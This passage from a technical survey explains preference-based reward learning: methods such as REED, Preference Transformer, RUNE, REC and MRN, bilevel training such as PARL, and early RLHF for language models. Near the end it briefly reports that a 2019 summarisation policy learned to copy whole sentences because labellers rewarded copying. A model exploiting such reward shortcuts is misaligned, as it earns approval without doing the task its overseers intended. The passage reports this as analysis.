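The 83 and 66 per cent figures come from different versions of REED, although both versions clearly beat PEBBLE on both tasks. To calculate each figure, Metcalf and colleagues divide the return of the policy trained on the learned reward by that of the policy trained on the true reward throughout training, and average the ratios. A method that learns faster therefore scores higher even if it ends up at the same level.

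In the later conference version, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2023), by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, REED with 50 labels performs as well as PEBBLE with 500 on the Quadruped, but somewhat worse on the Walker and Cheetah. The paper claims more generally that REED with 50 labels matches existing methods with 500.

REED helped Preference PPO less. With 50 labels, the contrastive version raised the ratio from 0.68 to 1.2 on the Quadruped but only from 0.51 to 0.58 on the Walker, and the ratio fell slightly on the Cheetah. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a lack of variety in the experience, because a policy that learns slowly keeps producing similar steps.

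They also describe the gains as especially pronounced when some labels are wrong, but their results are more mixed. When the teacher got 10 per cent of answers wrong, contrastive REED raised PEBBLE's ratio on the Quadruped only from 0.40 to 0.49 with 50 labels, a much smaller gain than with perfect labels. This isn't surprising, because knowing how the robot moves doesn't reveal which labels are wrong.

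Two control experiments help show where the gains come from. In one, Metcalf and colleagues replaced the dynamics loss with another self-supervised loss, which trains the network to recognise altered copies of the same image. On the Walker with image input and 50 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.06 with this loss, while the two versions of REED scored 0.18 and 0.28. Predicting the next state therefore seems to matter for locomotion.

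The other control kept the separate layers for state and action but dropped the dynamics loss. It did slightly worse than plain PEBBLE on the Walker but better than REED on the button-pressing task. On that task, with 2,500 labels and averaged over six simulated teachers, PEBBLE reached 0.35, the separate layers alone 0.53, and contrastive REED 0.47. The separate layers also beat REED with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the new layers make no meaningful difference in general, but on button pressing the layers account for the whole gain.

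REED may also make the policy easier to train by changing the reward less. When labels were few, its predicted reward for the same recorded step varied less from one update to the next than PEBBLE's did. There was little difference from about 500 labels onward.

Metcalf and colleagues also froze the finished reward models and trained new SAC policies on them. On the Quadruped, new policies trained with a REED reward did better than the original policies with more than 200 labels, and learned even faster than SAC on the true reward. On the Walker, they usually did slightly worse than the originals. These results are more encouraging than those of McKinney and colleagues, perhaps because REED's hidden layers train on everything in the buffer, including the bad early behaviour that few labelled clips show.

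### A reward that depends on earlier steps

REED still scores each state-action pair separately. People watching a clip can remember earlier steps, so their judgement of a step may depend on what came before it. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a reward network that scores each step based on that step and the ones before it, and can give some steps more weight than others.

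The network takes in a whole segment. Its causal self-attention layers produce an embedding (a list of numbers) for each step, using that step and the earlier ones but none of the later ones. A final attention layer turns each embedding into a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a reward r̂ₜ. This layer is bidirectional, so every step can attend to every other. *PEARL* (2023), a paper on transferring preferences between robot tasks, writes its output for step i as

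zᵢ = Σₜ softmax(qᵢ · k)ₜ r̂ₜ

The softmax turns the matches between step i's query and all the keys into positive weights that sum to 1. Averaging zᵢ over all the steps gives a weighted average of the rewards, Σ wₜr̂ₜ, where wₜ is the average attention that step t receives. The Bradley-Terry formula uses this weighted average in place of the plain sum. The comparisons train the weights and the rewards together, without an extra loss.

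A label's push on r̂ₜ is therefore proportional to wₜ instead of equal for every step. In the earlier example of a robot that stumbles and then recovers, the total push was 0.269. If the recovery has a weight of 0.5 and the stumble 0.01, their rewards get pushes of 0.135 and 0.003, so the stumble gets almost none of the credit for the preferred clip. But the network has to learn these weights from the same comparisons, and it may not find the steps that people cared about.

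The policy needs one reward per step, so the program gives the transformer the recent history up to step t and uses r̂ₜ as the reward. It leaves out the weight wₜ, which depends on the whole segment, including what happens after step t. The policy therefore maximises an unweighted sum of rewards, although the transformer learned to predict choices from a weighted sum.

The weighted average used to predict preferences and the unweighted total used to train the policy can rank clips differently. Suppose clip A has two steps with rewards of 1.0 and 0.2, clip B has rewards of 0.2 and 0.5, and the weights in both clips are 0.1 and 0.9. The weighted averages are 0.28 for A and 0.47 for B, so the network predicts that people prefer B. The unweighted totals are 1.2 for A and 0.7 for B, so the policy receives more reward from A. A reward model of this kind could therefore predict every held-out label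 correctly and still train the policy towards the wrong behaviour.

The other mismatch arises when the reward depends on the history but the policy and critic receive only the current state. Suppose they receive only a robot's current position, and the reward at the goal is 1 if the robot visited a checkpoint first and 0 if it didn't. If half the recorded routes passed the checkpoint, a critic trained by squared error learns a value of 0.5 for reaching the goal by either kind of route. With γ = 0.99, a direct route of five steps then looks worth 0.475 and a detour of eight steps through the checkpoint 0.461. The policy therefore goes straight to the goal and earns nothing, while the detour would have earned a discounted reward of about 0.92.

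The obvious remedy is to give the policy and critic the same history as the reward model, or to add the missing fact to the state. In the example, one bit recording the visit to the checkpoint would be enough. The problem is smaller when the state already contains most of what matters, such as the positions and speeds of all the joints.

Kim and colleagues report that agents trained with preferences from real people solved navigation, locomotion and manipulation tasks from the D4RL and Robomimic benchmarks, so the mismatches don't always prevent learning. But they trained these policies offline, on recorded data and with a finished reward model, so the results don't show how the design would behave if the two networks kept changing each other's data. Relabelling a replay buffer would also take more computation than in PEBBLE, because each stored step needs its own stretch of history.

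### Rewarding the policy for uncertainty

Earlier systems used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which clips people should label. RUNE, which Liang, Shu and colleagues introduced in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also uses it to decide where the policy should go. It keeps PEBBLE's networks and their loss, and gives the policy

reward = r̄ + βs

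where r̄ is the mean of the ensemble's predictions for a step, s is their standard deviation, and β is a weight that shrinks during training. Suppose three reward models predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for one step, and 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 for another. Both means are 0.5, but the standard deviations are 0.33 and 0.04. With β = 0.05, the rewards are 0.516 and 0.502, so the policy slightly favours the step that the models disagree about. Clips of that behaviour then reach the labeller, and the new labels should reduce the disagreement.

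The bonus carries some risk because it sends the policy to places where the reward models have little data and may badly overestimate the reward. It makes sense only while someone can still label the policy's behavior, so β has to shrink before the labels run out.

Metcalf and colleagues compared RUNE with PEBBLE on synthetic labels. In eight settings across Walker-walk, Cheetah-run, button pressing and sweeping, RUNE was ahead by 0.01 or 0.02 in four and behind by 0.03 to 0.25 in the other four. They were testing a rival method and the runs varied a lot, but these results show no clear advantage for RUNE's bonus.

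In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2026), Merk, Geles and colleagues use ensemble disagreement in the preference formula as well. They apply their method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), to a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, that learns to fly repeated vertical loops. They use PPO to train the policy, which takes 19 numbers for position, velocity, orientation, rotation and the previous action, and outputs the total thrust and three rotation rates.

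Five reward networks take in the same 19 numbers and the new action. Each has two layers of 256 units and about 72,000 weights. The policy has two layers of 128 units and about 20,000 weights, so each reward network is larger than the policy, unlike in PEBBLE.

Each network predicts one reward per step. Let mₜ be the mean of the five predictions at step t and sₜ their standard deviation. REC treats the true reward of the step as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. If the draws at different steps are independent, their means and variances add up, so the total reward of segment A is also normal, with

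M(A) = Σ mₜ and S(A)² = Σ sₜ²

The difference between the totals of A and B is then normal with mean M(A) − M(B) and variance S(A)² + S(B)². The probability that A is better is the probability that this difference is above zero:

P(A over B) = Φ( [M(A) − M(B)] / √[S(A)² + S(B)²] )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The cross-entropy loss stays the same, except that this probability replaces the Bradley-Terry one.

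Suppose two segments have mean total rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, each segment has 64 steps, and the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.05 at every step. Each total then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √64 = 0.4, and the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2 = 0.566. The probability that the first segment is preferred is Φ(1/0.566) = 0.96. If the standard deviation at every step is four times as large, the probability falls to 0.67. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.731 in both cases.

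The independence assumption is doubtful. A network that overrates one step of a loop probably overrates the next too, because the two look nearly the same. If each network's error were the same at every step of a segment, the total would have a standard deviation of 64 × 0.05 = 3.2, eight times the figure under independence. REC may therefore greatly understate the uncertainty for long segments. Calculating the spread of the five networks' totals directly would avoid the assumption.

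An extra loss, (s̄ − 0.05)², keeps s̄, the average standard deviation over the labelled steps, close to 0.05. Merk and colleagues add it because the networks could otherwise converge on identical predictions. As the standard deviations approach zero, the formula approaches a hard threshold that gives the clip with the higher mean a probability of 1, so a single wrong label would produce an enormous loss. Merk and colleagues say instead that the formula would become the Bradley-Terry model. The target of 0.05 also sets the scale of the reward, which they don't mention. Multiplying every prediction by ten doesn't change the value of Φ, because the means and standard deviations grow together.

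REC's policy receives the mean prediction plus a random bonus, which is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation sₜ. The bonus averages about 0.8sₜ, or 0.04 when sₜ is 0.05. Before each retraining, the program tests the five networks on the newest labels and restarts the worst one from random weights, which helps keep the ensemble varied.

Merk and colleagues added these parts to Preference PPO one at a time. The table gives each version's highest average score during training, with 1,000 synthetic labels and three runs.

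| Method | Quadrotor loops | Walker-walk |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on the hand-written reward | 432 ± 191 | 931 ± 12 |
| Preference PPO | 239 ± 158 | 719 ± 9 |
| with the new preference formula | 281 ± 187 | 778 ± 66 |
| with the random bonus as well | 154 ± 174 | 829 ± 56 |
| with restarts as well (REC) | 382 ± 81 | 815 ± 43 |

On the quadrotor, REC reached 88.4 per cent of the score of PPO trained on the hand-written reward, and Preference PPO reached 55.2 per cent. With three runs and this much variation, the gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The gain on Walker-walk is smaller but more consistent.

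Merk and colleagues say that the formula and the bonus contributed most on both tasks. On the quadrotor, though, adding the bonus to the new formula nearly halved the score, and the score rose above that of the formula alone only when restarts were added too. A bonus for disagreement may need an ensemble that stays varied, but they didn't test restarts without the bonus.

They also trained REC with one human annotator, who gave 1,000 usable labels. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Excluding ties, the annotator's choices matched the hand-written reward on only 60.7 per cent of pairs. Merk and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the hand-written reward, and they may be right, because smoothness and timing are hard to put in a formula. But many of the pairs may have been close calls, and nobody checked how consistently the annotator would label the same pair twice.

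The policies then flew a real 220-gram drone without further training. All four performed continuous loops, including the one from plain Preference PPO and the one from the hand-written reward. The flights show that policies trained on preferences can transfer from simulation to a real drone, but they are no evidence that REC is better than plain Preference PPO. With human labels and the same settings, REC also learned a vertical figure of eight, which had no hand-written reward, and the drone flew that too.

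### Constraints on the hidden layers

Uncertainty can also come from people who disagree with one another. Xue, An and colleagues (2023) address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* by restricting the reward network's latent space, the numbers in a hidden layer from which it computes the reward. For each step, the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for every latent number. An extra loss penalises the distance of this distribution from a standard normal one. For one latent number, the penalty is

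½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

The penalty is zero when m = 0 and s = 1, and 2 when m = 2 and s = 1. An unusual encoding for a step reduces the total loss only if it lowers the preference loss by more than it raises the penalty. Fitting a pattern that many labels support can lower the preference loss that much, but fitting a single label that contradicts the others usually can't. If the penalty is too strong, all steps get nearly the same encoding and the reward loses detail.

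The method also gives more weight to the ensemble members that are more confident about a step. The policy still receives one reward per step and trains as usual. Xue and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks, mainly with simulated annotators who disagreed. Disagreements between real people may be harder to handle, because they can reflect different goals rather than random errors, and a single reward function can't satisfy conflicting goals.

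Another way to shape the hidden layer is to ask people why they chose a clip. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a simulated off-road vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People labelled all 350 comparisons in the dataset, each time comparing two drives and ticking reasons such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness.

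The reward network takes hand-chosen features of each step, including progress towards the goal and distance to the nearest obstacle. A hidden layer of 256 units feeds two outputs. The first is the reward for the step, and the second uses the hidden layer's average over the clip to predict which reasons people ticked. The reasons affect the reward only through the shared hidden layer, and the policy never receives the predicted reasons. The total reward is an ordinary task reward plus the frozen reward model's output multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2.

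Nayak and colleagues also tried a simple regularisation loss that penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward between consecutive steps. Three people compared the resulting drives without knowing which policy produced each one.

| Training of the reward model | Success, weight 0.1 | Preferred by raters, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred by raters, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
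| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| with reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| with regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| with both | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to the comparisons improved results. But regularisation alone did better than reasons alone on every measure in the table, and it requires no extra work from the labellers. Adding reasons to regularisation raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other.

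The penalty on sudden changes may matter more here than in other systems because the reward model discounts later steps when it adds up a clip. With the listed factor of 0.9, the fiftieth step after the start has about half a per cent of the first step's weight. A comparison therefore provides almost no direct information about rewards at the end of a long drive, and smoothing ties those rewards to the earlier ones. This is only a guess, as Nayak and colleagues did not test the two penalties separately. For a small dataset like theirs, it would make sense to try the penalties before asking people for reasons.

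## Training the reward model through the policy's own learning

Unlike the systems described so far, two systems from 2022 and 2023 update the reward model by differentiating through the policy's learning. They treat joint training as a bilevel problem. The lower level trains the policy or its critic on the current reward, and the upper level adjusts the reward so that the trained policy or critic fits people's preferences.

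Game theorists call this arrangement a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. The reward model is the leader, and each of its updates takes into account the best response of the policy, which is the follower. In ordinary alternating training, each network only responds to the other's last update.

### The gradient that alternation leaves out

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, start from the fact that the policy produces the clips that people label. The policy depends on the reward model's weights, so the clips do too. Let w be those weights, and let p(A, B) be the probability that the best policy for the current reward produces clips A and B. Let ℓ(A, B) be the cross-entropy loss on that pair, averaged over the answers a person might give. The upper-level loss is then

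L(w) = Σ p(A, B) ℓ(A, B)

summed over all possible pairs. Both factors depend on w, so the product rule gives

dL/dw = Σ p · dℓ/dw + Σ ℓ · dp/dw

Since dp/dw = p · d(log p)/dw, both sums are averages over pairs that the policy produces:

dL/dw = average of [dℓ/dw] + average of [ℓ · d(log p)/dw]

Ordinary reward training estimates the direct term, on the left, which treats the clips as given. The shift term, on the right, accounts for the change in which clips the policy produces. Neither the physics of the task nor a person's answer to a given pair depends on w, so d(log p)/dw is the sum of d(log π(a|s))/dw over the steps of both clips.

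Chakraborty and colleagues say that earlier methods use an incorrect objective because they ignore this dependence. But using the full gradient can make the policy worse. For example, a policy might face a single choice between action X, with reward w, and action Y, with reward 0. If SAC's bonus for randomness has a weight of 1, the best policy chooses X with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ). If people prefer X in 73.1 per cent of comparisons, that fits w = 1.

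At w = 1, the policy also chooses X 73.1 per cent of the time. Two clips from this policy show different actions in 39.3 per cent of cases, and the average loss on those pairs is 0.582. The other pairs show the same action twice, so either clip is equally likely to be preferred and the loss is 0.693. The direct term is zero because the predictions match the labels. The shift term is 0.020 because a higher w makes pairs with different actions rarer, and those pairs have the lower loss. Gradient descent therefore lowers w. The total loss is smallest at about w = 0.80, where the policy chooses the better action only 69 per cent of the time.

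The upper-level loss measures how well the reward model predicts labels, so it favours behaviour whose labels are easy to predict, whether or not people like that behaviour. The problem is smaller when labels are consistent, because the loss can then approach zero on every pair except near-ties.

Since 2017, systems that use ordinary alternation have also responded to the shift after it happens, by continuing to collect clips from new policies. For labels already in the dataset, the direct term is the whole gradient, because changing the reward model can't alter a recorded clip.

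### From a changed reward to a changed policy

The shift term is hard to compute because nobody has a formula for the best policy as a function of the reward. Let θ* be that policy's weights and V its return under the current reward. At the best policy, the slope of V with respect to θ is zero, and it must still be zero at the new best policy after a small change in w. Differentiating this condition gives

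dθ*/dw = −(∂²V/∂θ²)⁻¹ · ∂²V/∂θ∂w

The last factor is the change in the slope caused by the new reward. The inverse of the curvature determines how far θ must move to bring the slope back to zero. For a neural network, the curvature is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. PEBBLE's policy for the Walker has about 1.1 million weights, so its matrix would have about 1.2 trillion entries and need nearly 5 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

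A-PARL, the algorithm that goes with PARL, replaces the best policy with the one reached after a limited number of policy updates. In their experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues used software that differentiates through training steps, and first-order approximations to make the computation manageable. They don't specify which parts of the full gradient these approximations keep.

Their formula for the curvature matrix is also incomplete. It averages the second derivatives of log π, weighted by reward, over the policy's trajectories, but leaves out the effect of θ on which trajectories occur. They criticise other methods for ignoring the same kind of dependence.

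In tests with simulated teachers and five runs per task, A-PARL learned faster than PEBBLE and SURF on the Walker, door-opening and button-pressing tasks. It performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward, and Chakraborty and colleagues report that it cut the samples required by up to 63 per cent. In their door example, A-PARL's policy opened the door after 500,000 steps, while PEBBLE's policy got stuck.

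PARL limits the data augmentation in SURF and acknowledges that more of it could improve SURF's results considerably. It also compares A-PARL only with other systems, not with a version that lacks the shift term, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the term that motivates the method.

### Testing the critic on the labels

*Meta-Reward-Net* (MRN; Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) adds a bilevel update to PEBBLE. It avoids the curvature matrix by differentiating through only one critic update. Because MRN uses stored labels, PARL's shift term doesn't arise, and the gradient passes through the critic instead.

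MRN uses the critic to predict preferences. Let Q(A) be the critic's value for the first state and action of clip A. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(Q(B) − Q(A))]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the critic's values in place of the summed rewards. Each bilevel update has four steps.

1. The reward model computes rewards for a batch from the replay buffer, and a copy of the critic makes one trial update on them.
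2. The updated copy predicts the stored preference labels, and the program computes the cross-entropy loss.
3. The gradient of this loss passes back through the trial update to the rewards, and from there to the reward model's weights, which the program then updates.
4. The program recomputes the rewards for the same batch and updates the real critic, then the policy.

Only the critic has a trial update. The policy doesn't change until step 4.

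A critic with a single parameter shows how the gradient gets through. Suppose each clip has one step, so the critic's target for clip A is simply its reward r. With a step size of a, the trial update is

Q′ = Q − a(Q − r)

and the derivative of Q′ with respect to r is a. Let Q = 0.5, r = 1.5 and a = 0.1, so that Q′ = 0.6. If the critic's value for clip B is 1.0, the updated critic gives a probability of 0.401 that the person prefers A. If the person did prefer A, the derivative of the loss with respect to Q′ is 0.401 − 1 = −0.599. Multiplying by a gives −0.060 for the derivative with respect to r, so gradient descent raises the reward for A.

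In the full network, the derivative of the loss with respect to the reward of a replayed step is

2a · (∂loss/∂θ) · (∂Q/∂θ)

where θ now stands for the critic's weights. The first gradient comes from the labelled clips and the second from the replayed step. If the step resembles the start of a preferred clip, raising its value also raises the value of that clip and lowers the loss, so its reward goes up. This calculation needs only first derivatives of the two networks, because the reward enters the critic's squared error as a plain number subtracted from Q.

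However, one update captures only part of the critic's response. In the one-parameter example, a fully trained critic would have Q = r, so the true derivative is 1. After n updates on the same reward, the derivative is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. With a = 0.1, this is 0.1 after one update and 0.65 after ten.

In a longer task, the omission also affects which steps get credit. One trial update uses a reward to adjust the value of its own step, but later updates are needed to pass it back to earlier steps. MRN tests the critic on the first step of each clip, so a reward 30 steps into the clip affects the test only if the critic generalises between the two states.

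Liu and colleagues also treat the critic's value as the expected return of the clip, but the critic predicts the return over the rest of the episode. With γ = 0.99 and clips of 50 steps, about 60 per cent of the discounted weight in a long episode lies beyond the end of the clip. The prediction is based on the current policy choosing the later actions, which may differ from those in the recording.

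In the one-parameter example, suppose the reward model already ranks A and B correctly, giving them 1.5 and 1.0, and the critic is wrong only because it has not caught up. The gradient still raises the reward for A, which may be too high once the critic catches up. Liu and colleagues therefore also keep the ordinary loss on the reward model's own predictions, and argue that training needs both losses. Both use the same labels, so a wrong label distorts both. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) include MRN in a review of preference-based methods and describe most of these methods as vulnerable to wrong labels.

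### Gains that shrink as labels increase

Liu and colleagues tested MRN on three locomotion tasks and six Meta-world manipulation tasks. The labels were synthetic and always correct, and each result comes from ten runs.

| Task | Labels | Steps between bilevel updates |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah | 100 | 5,000 |
| Button Press | 100 | 5,000 |
| Window Open | 100 | 5,000 |
| Quadruped | 700 | 3,000 |
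| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Door Open | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Sweep Into | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The bilevel updates add little computation because they are rare. A million steps include 1,000 of them on the Walker and 100 on Door Open, while the ordinary critic update happens at every step.

Liu and colleagues compared MRN with Preference PPO, PEBBLE, SURF, and SAC trained on the true reward. They report that MRN beat the other preference-based methods by a large margin but still did worse than SAC on the manipulation tasks. Preference PPO failed on most of those tasks with so few labels.

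They then varied the number of labels on Walker and Door Open from 100 to 2,000, with five runs each. MRN's advantage over PEBBLE and SURF was clearest with few labels and shrank as the number increased. Collecting more labels may often be the simpler solution. Contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate going from 100 labels to 1,000 would take an extra 45 to 75 minutes.

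Liu and colleagues attribute MRN's gains partly to a more accurate critic. They measured the mean squared error between each critic's values and the true ones.

| Method | Walker | Door Open |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| SURF | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.32 |
| MRN | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| SAC on the true reward | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.01 |

MRN has the lowest error of the three preference-based methods on both tasks, but its lead over PEBBLE is only about one and a half standard errors. This small lead is weak evidence for the explanation, though it doesn't cast doubt on MRN's better task performance.

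### What the convergence proofs assume

For A-PARL, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the upper-level objective falls in proportion to 1/T over T reward updates. The reward model therefore approaches a point where small changes no longer help, though this may not be the best point. The proof assumes exact gradients instead of estimates from sampled trajectories. It also assumes that the policy makes one more update in each round than in the previous one, so 1,000 reward updates require about 500,000 policy updates.

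The curvature matrix must also have no zero eigenvalues, so the return can't be flat in any direction around the best policy. Chakraborty and colleagues justify this condition for policies that compute action probabilities from fixed features. The condition fails for ordinary ReLU networks. Doubling the weights into a hidden unit, including its bias, and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so there is always a flat direction.

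MRN's guaranteed convergence rate is slower. The smallest squared gradient of its upper-level loss over T updates falls in proportion to 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many updates. The proof assumes bounded gradients and a twice-differentiable reward function. It also caps the critic's step size at c/T for some constant c, so the step sizes over T updates add up to at most c. Because the gradients are bounded, the critic can then move only a limited distance, however long it trains. SAC normally uses a fixed learning rate, so we can infer little about the experiments from this proof.

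A different approach replaces the lower level with a penalty. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) points out that existing methods based on implicit gradients need a strongly convex lower level, a bowl-shaped problem with a single minimum, which reinforcement learning doesn't provide. It adds a penalty to the upper-level loss for the gap between the policy's return and the best return possible under the current reward. The one-parameter critic has a simple equivalent:

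loss(Q) + (λ/2)(Q − r)²

At the best Q, the derivative of the whole expression with respect to Q is zero, so the derivative of the label loss equals −λ(Q − r). The derivative of the whole expression with respect to r is also −λ(Q − r), so the reward model is trained with the full gradient of the label loss, without any second derivatives. The slope of the label loss is never steeper than 1, so with λ = 100 the critic ends up within 0.01 of its target.

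The paper proves that its first-order algorithm converges, and gives minimum values of λ that keep the lower-level gap below a chosen size. Its framework also covers leader-follower games and lower levels that are two-player zero-sum games. In practice, though, estimating the gap still requires a nearly optimal policy for the current reward. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) drops the requirement that the lower level be convex but still uses a gradient that passes through it, and treats learning from preferences as one application.

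More recent results are also mainly theoretical. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) describes work from 2025 that improved the bounds on how many samples such methods need. It notes that most analyses still assume an unconstrained policy, so they would not cover, for example, a robot that must limit its grip force.

### When alternation is good enough

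These proofs don't show whether the gains hold at scale, and neither do the experiments with MRN and A-PARL, which used simulated robots and synthetic labels. The full gradient is harder to compute for larger networks. MRN's one-step version would need less computation, but its advantage over PEBBLE had already shrunk by the time 2,000 labels were used.

Alternation is also simpler, and labeling more recent clips, as Hu and colleagues did with PEBBLE, is an easier way to fix part of the mismatch between clips and policy. For someone who can keep collecting labels and needs only the final policy, alternation with recent clips seems the better starting point.

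Bilevel training may be more useful for a reward model that has to train new policies later. In *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (2024), each round of reward training draws a task, starts a policy from supervised training and updates it several times on the current reward. The finished reward model then trains a policy on a new distribution of data. Reward training therefore repeatedly includes training a new policy, which frozen reward models did badly in Atari and HalfCheetah. A-PARL and MRN instead follow a single policy as it improves. Freezing an MRN reward model and training new policies on it from random weights would show whether bilevel updates help with reuse without those repeated fresh starts.

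## Language models: a reward model trained first, then the policy

Most language-model training uses a simpler sequence instead of alternating between the reward model and the policy. People compare a large set of responses, the reward model trains on the comparisons, and the policy then trains on scores from the frozen reward model. OpenAI researchers developed this method in three papers between 2019 and 2022.

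In the 2017 experiments, agents whose labels all came from the start of training sometimes behaved bizarrely, which suggested that training the reward model first might fail. Language models have an advantage over those agents because they start from pretrained weights, so even their first responses are sensible enough to compare. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to the kind of text that people compared.

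### From continuous labelling to batches

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues still collected labels during policy training for their harder tasks. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. Two tasks were to continue an excerpt from a book, one in a cheerful style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers picked the best of four responses.

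A run had 2 million episodes, each with one prompt and one response. The reward model was trained before the first episode and 19 more times during the run. Each time, it restarted from the pretrained language model and made one pass over all the labels collected so far. Labels came in faster at the beginning, as in the Atari systems, and policy training paused if the labellers fell behind.

The researchers also trained policies on labels that were all collected beforehand. On the style tasks, with 5,000 labels, this worked as well as continuous labelling. On the summaries, with 60,000 labels, people preferred the policy trained with continuous labelling on 64 per cent of Reddit posts and 65 per cent of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for Reddit.) These results come from single runs, and differences between runs were large. On Reddit, a policy trained on 60,000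 labels did worse than one trained on 30,000.

Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless recommended fixed batches for future work. Their system ran labelling, reward training and policy training together, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run, and it was hard to improve one part at a time. Checking the labellers was also difficult, because the reward model had often trained on a careless labeller's answers before anyone noticed. This hurt the summaries, because labellers seem to have treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and the policy learned to copy whole sentences. It copied 71 per cent of its sentences on Reddit and 98 per cent on news. The same labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to those written by people 96 per cent of the time.

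In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) switched to sending labellers large batches of summary pairs and retraining their models on all the labels collected so far. The slower pace left time to train the labellers, who then agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of a test set, compared with 73 per cent agreement among the researchers themselves.

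InstructGPT, a set of models that follow written instructions, was trained in the same sequence. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the steps can be repeated with new comparisons of the latest policy's responses. In practice, most of their comparisons used responses from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

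### The four networks

Policy training in this design uses four networks. Most of them start from a supervised model, which is a pretrained language model trained further to imitate examples written by people. The table follows the setup used by Stiennon and colleagues.

| Network | Starts from | Output | Updated during policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | the supervised model | a probability for each possible next token | yes |
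| Reference | the supervised model | a probability for each possible next token | no |
| Reward model | the supervised model with a new last layer, then trained on comparisons | one score for the whole response | no |
| Critic | the trained reward model | the reward still to come, estimated at every token | yes |

The reward model is a language model with one small change, a new last layer. At each position in the text, a language model computes a list of numbers that summarises everything up to that point. In the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the list has 1,280 numbers, and the last layer turns it into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The reward model replaces that layer with a randomly initialised one that has a single output, which reduces the layer's weights from about 64 million to 1,280. The system uses the output at the final token, where the list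 reflects both the prompt and the complete response.

Starting the critic from the reward model makes sense because both networks score text. The critic also has to score unfinished text, so it needs further training. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own weights, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had combined it with the policy. Separate weights prevent the critic's early updates from damaging what the policy learned in pretraining.

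Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to share weights between the policy and the reward model, and failed. They attribute this to an imbalance in training data, since the policy trained on 2 million episodes and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels. To train on as many examples as the policy, the reward model would need many passes over its labels, and it would memorise them. The 2018 Atari system had a similar imbalance, which may also help explain why attempts at sharing failed there.

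The reward model and critic can be the same size as the policy, smaller or larger. Stiennon and colleagues used policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights, each with a reward model and critic of equal size. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights, but used one reward model with 6 billion weights for all three, and critics of that same size.

They give several reasons for choosing a smaller reward model. Reward models with 175 billion weights could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for the critic. They would also have required much more computation. With the 175-billion policy, the four networks have 362 billion weights in total, compared with 700 billion if all four were full-sized. In early experiments, the smaller reward models led to equally good policies. Using the same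 reward model for every policy also made policies of different sizes easier to compare.

Ouyang and colleagues say in the paper's main text that this reward model started from the supervised model, but in the appendix they say the final version started from a GPT-3 model trained on public question-answering and reasoning datasets. They chose that model mostly for historical reasons. The choice seems to matter little, since they got similar results from either starting point.

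### Training on whole responses

Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. If people preferred response y₁ to y₂, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss from the robot systems, with one score per response in place of a sum over steps.

To get more comparisons from each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses, which gave up to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. They solved this by putting all the pairs for a prompt into the same update, which also let the network process each response only once.

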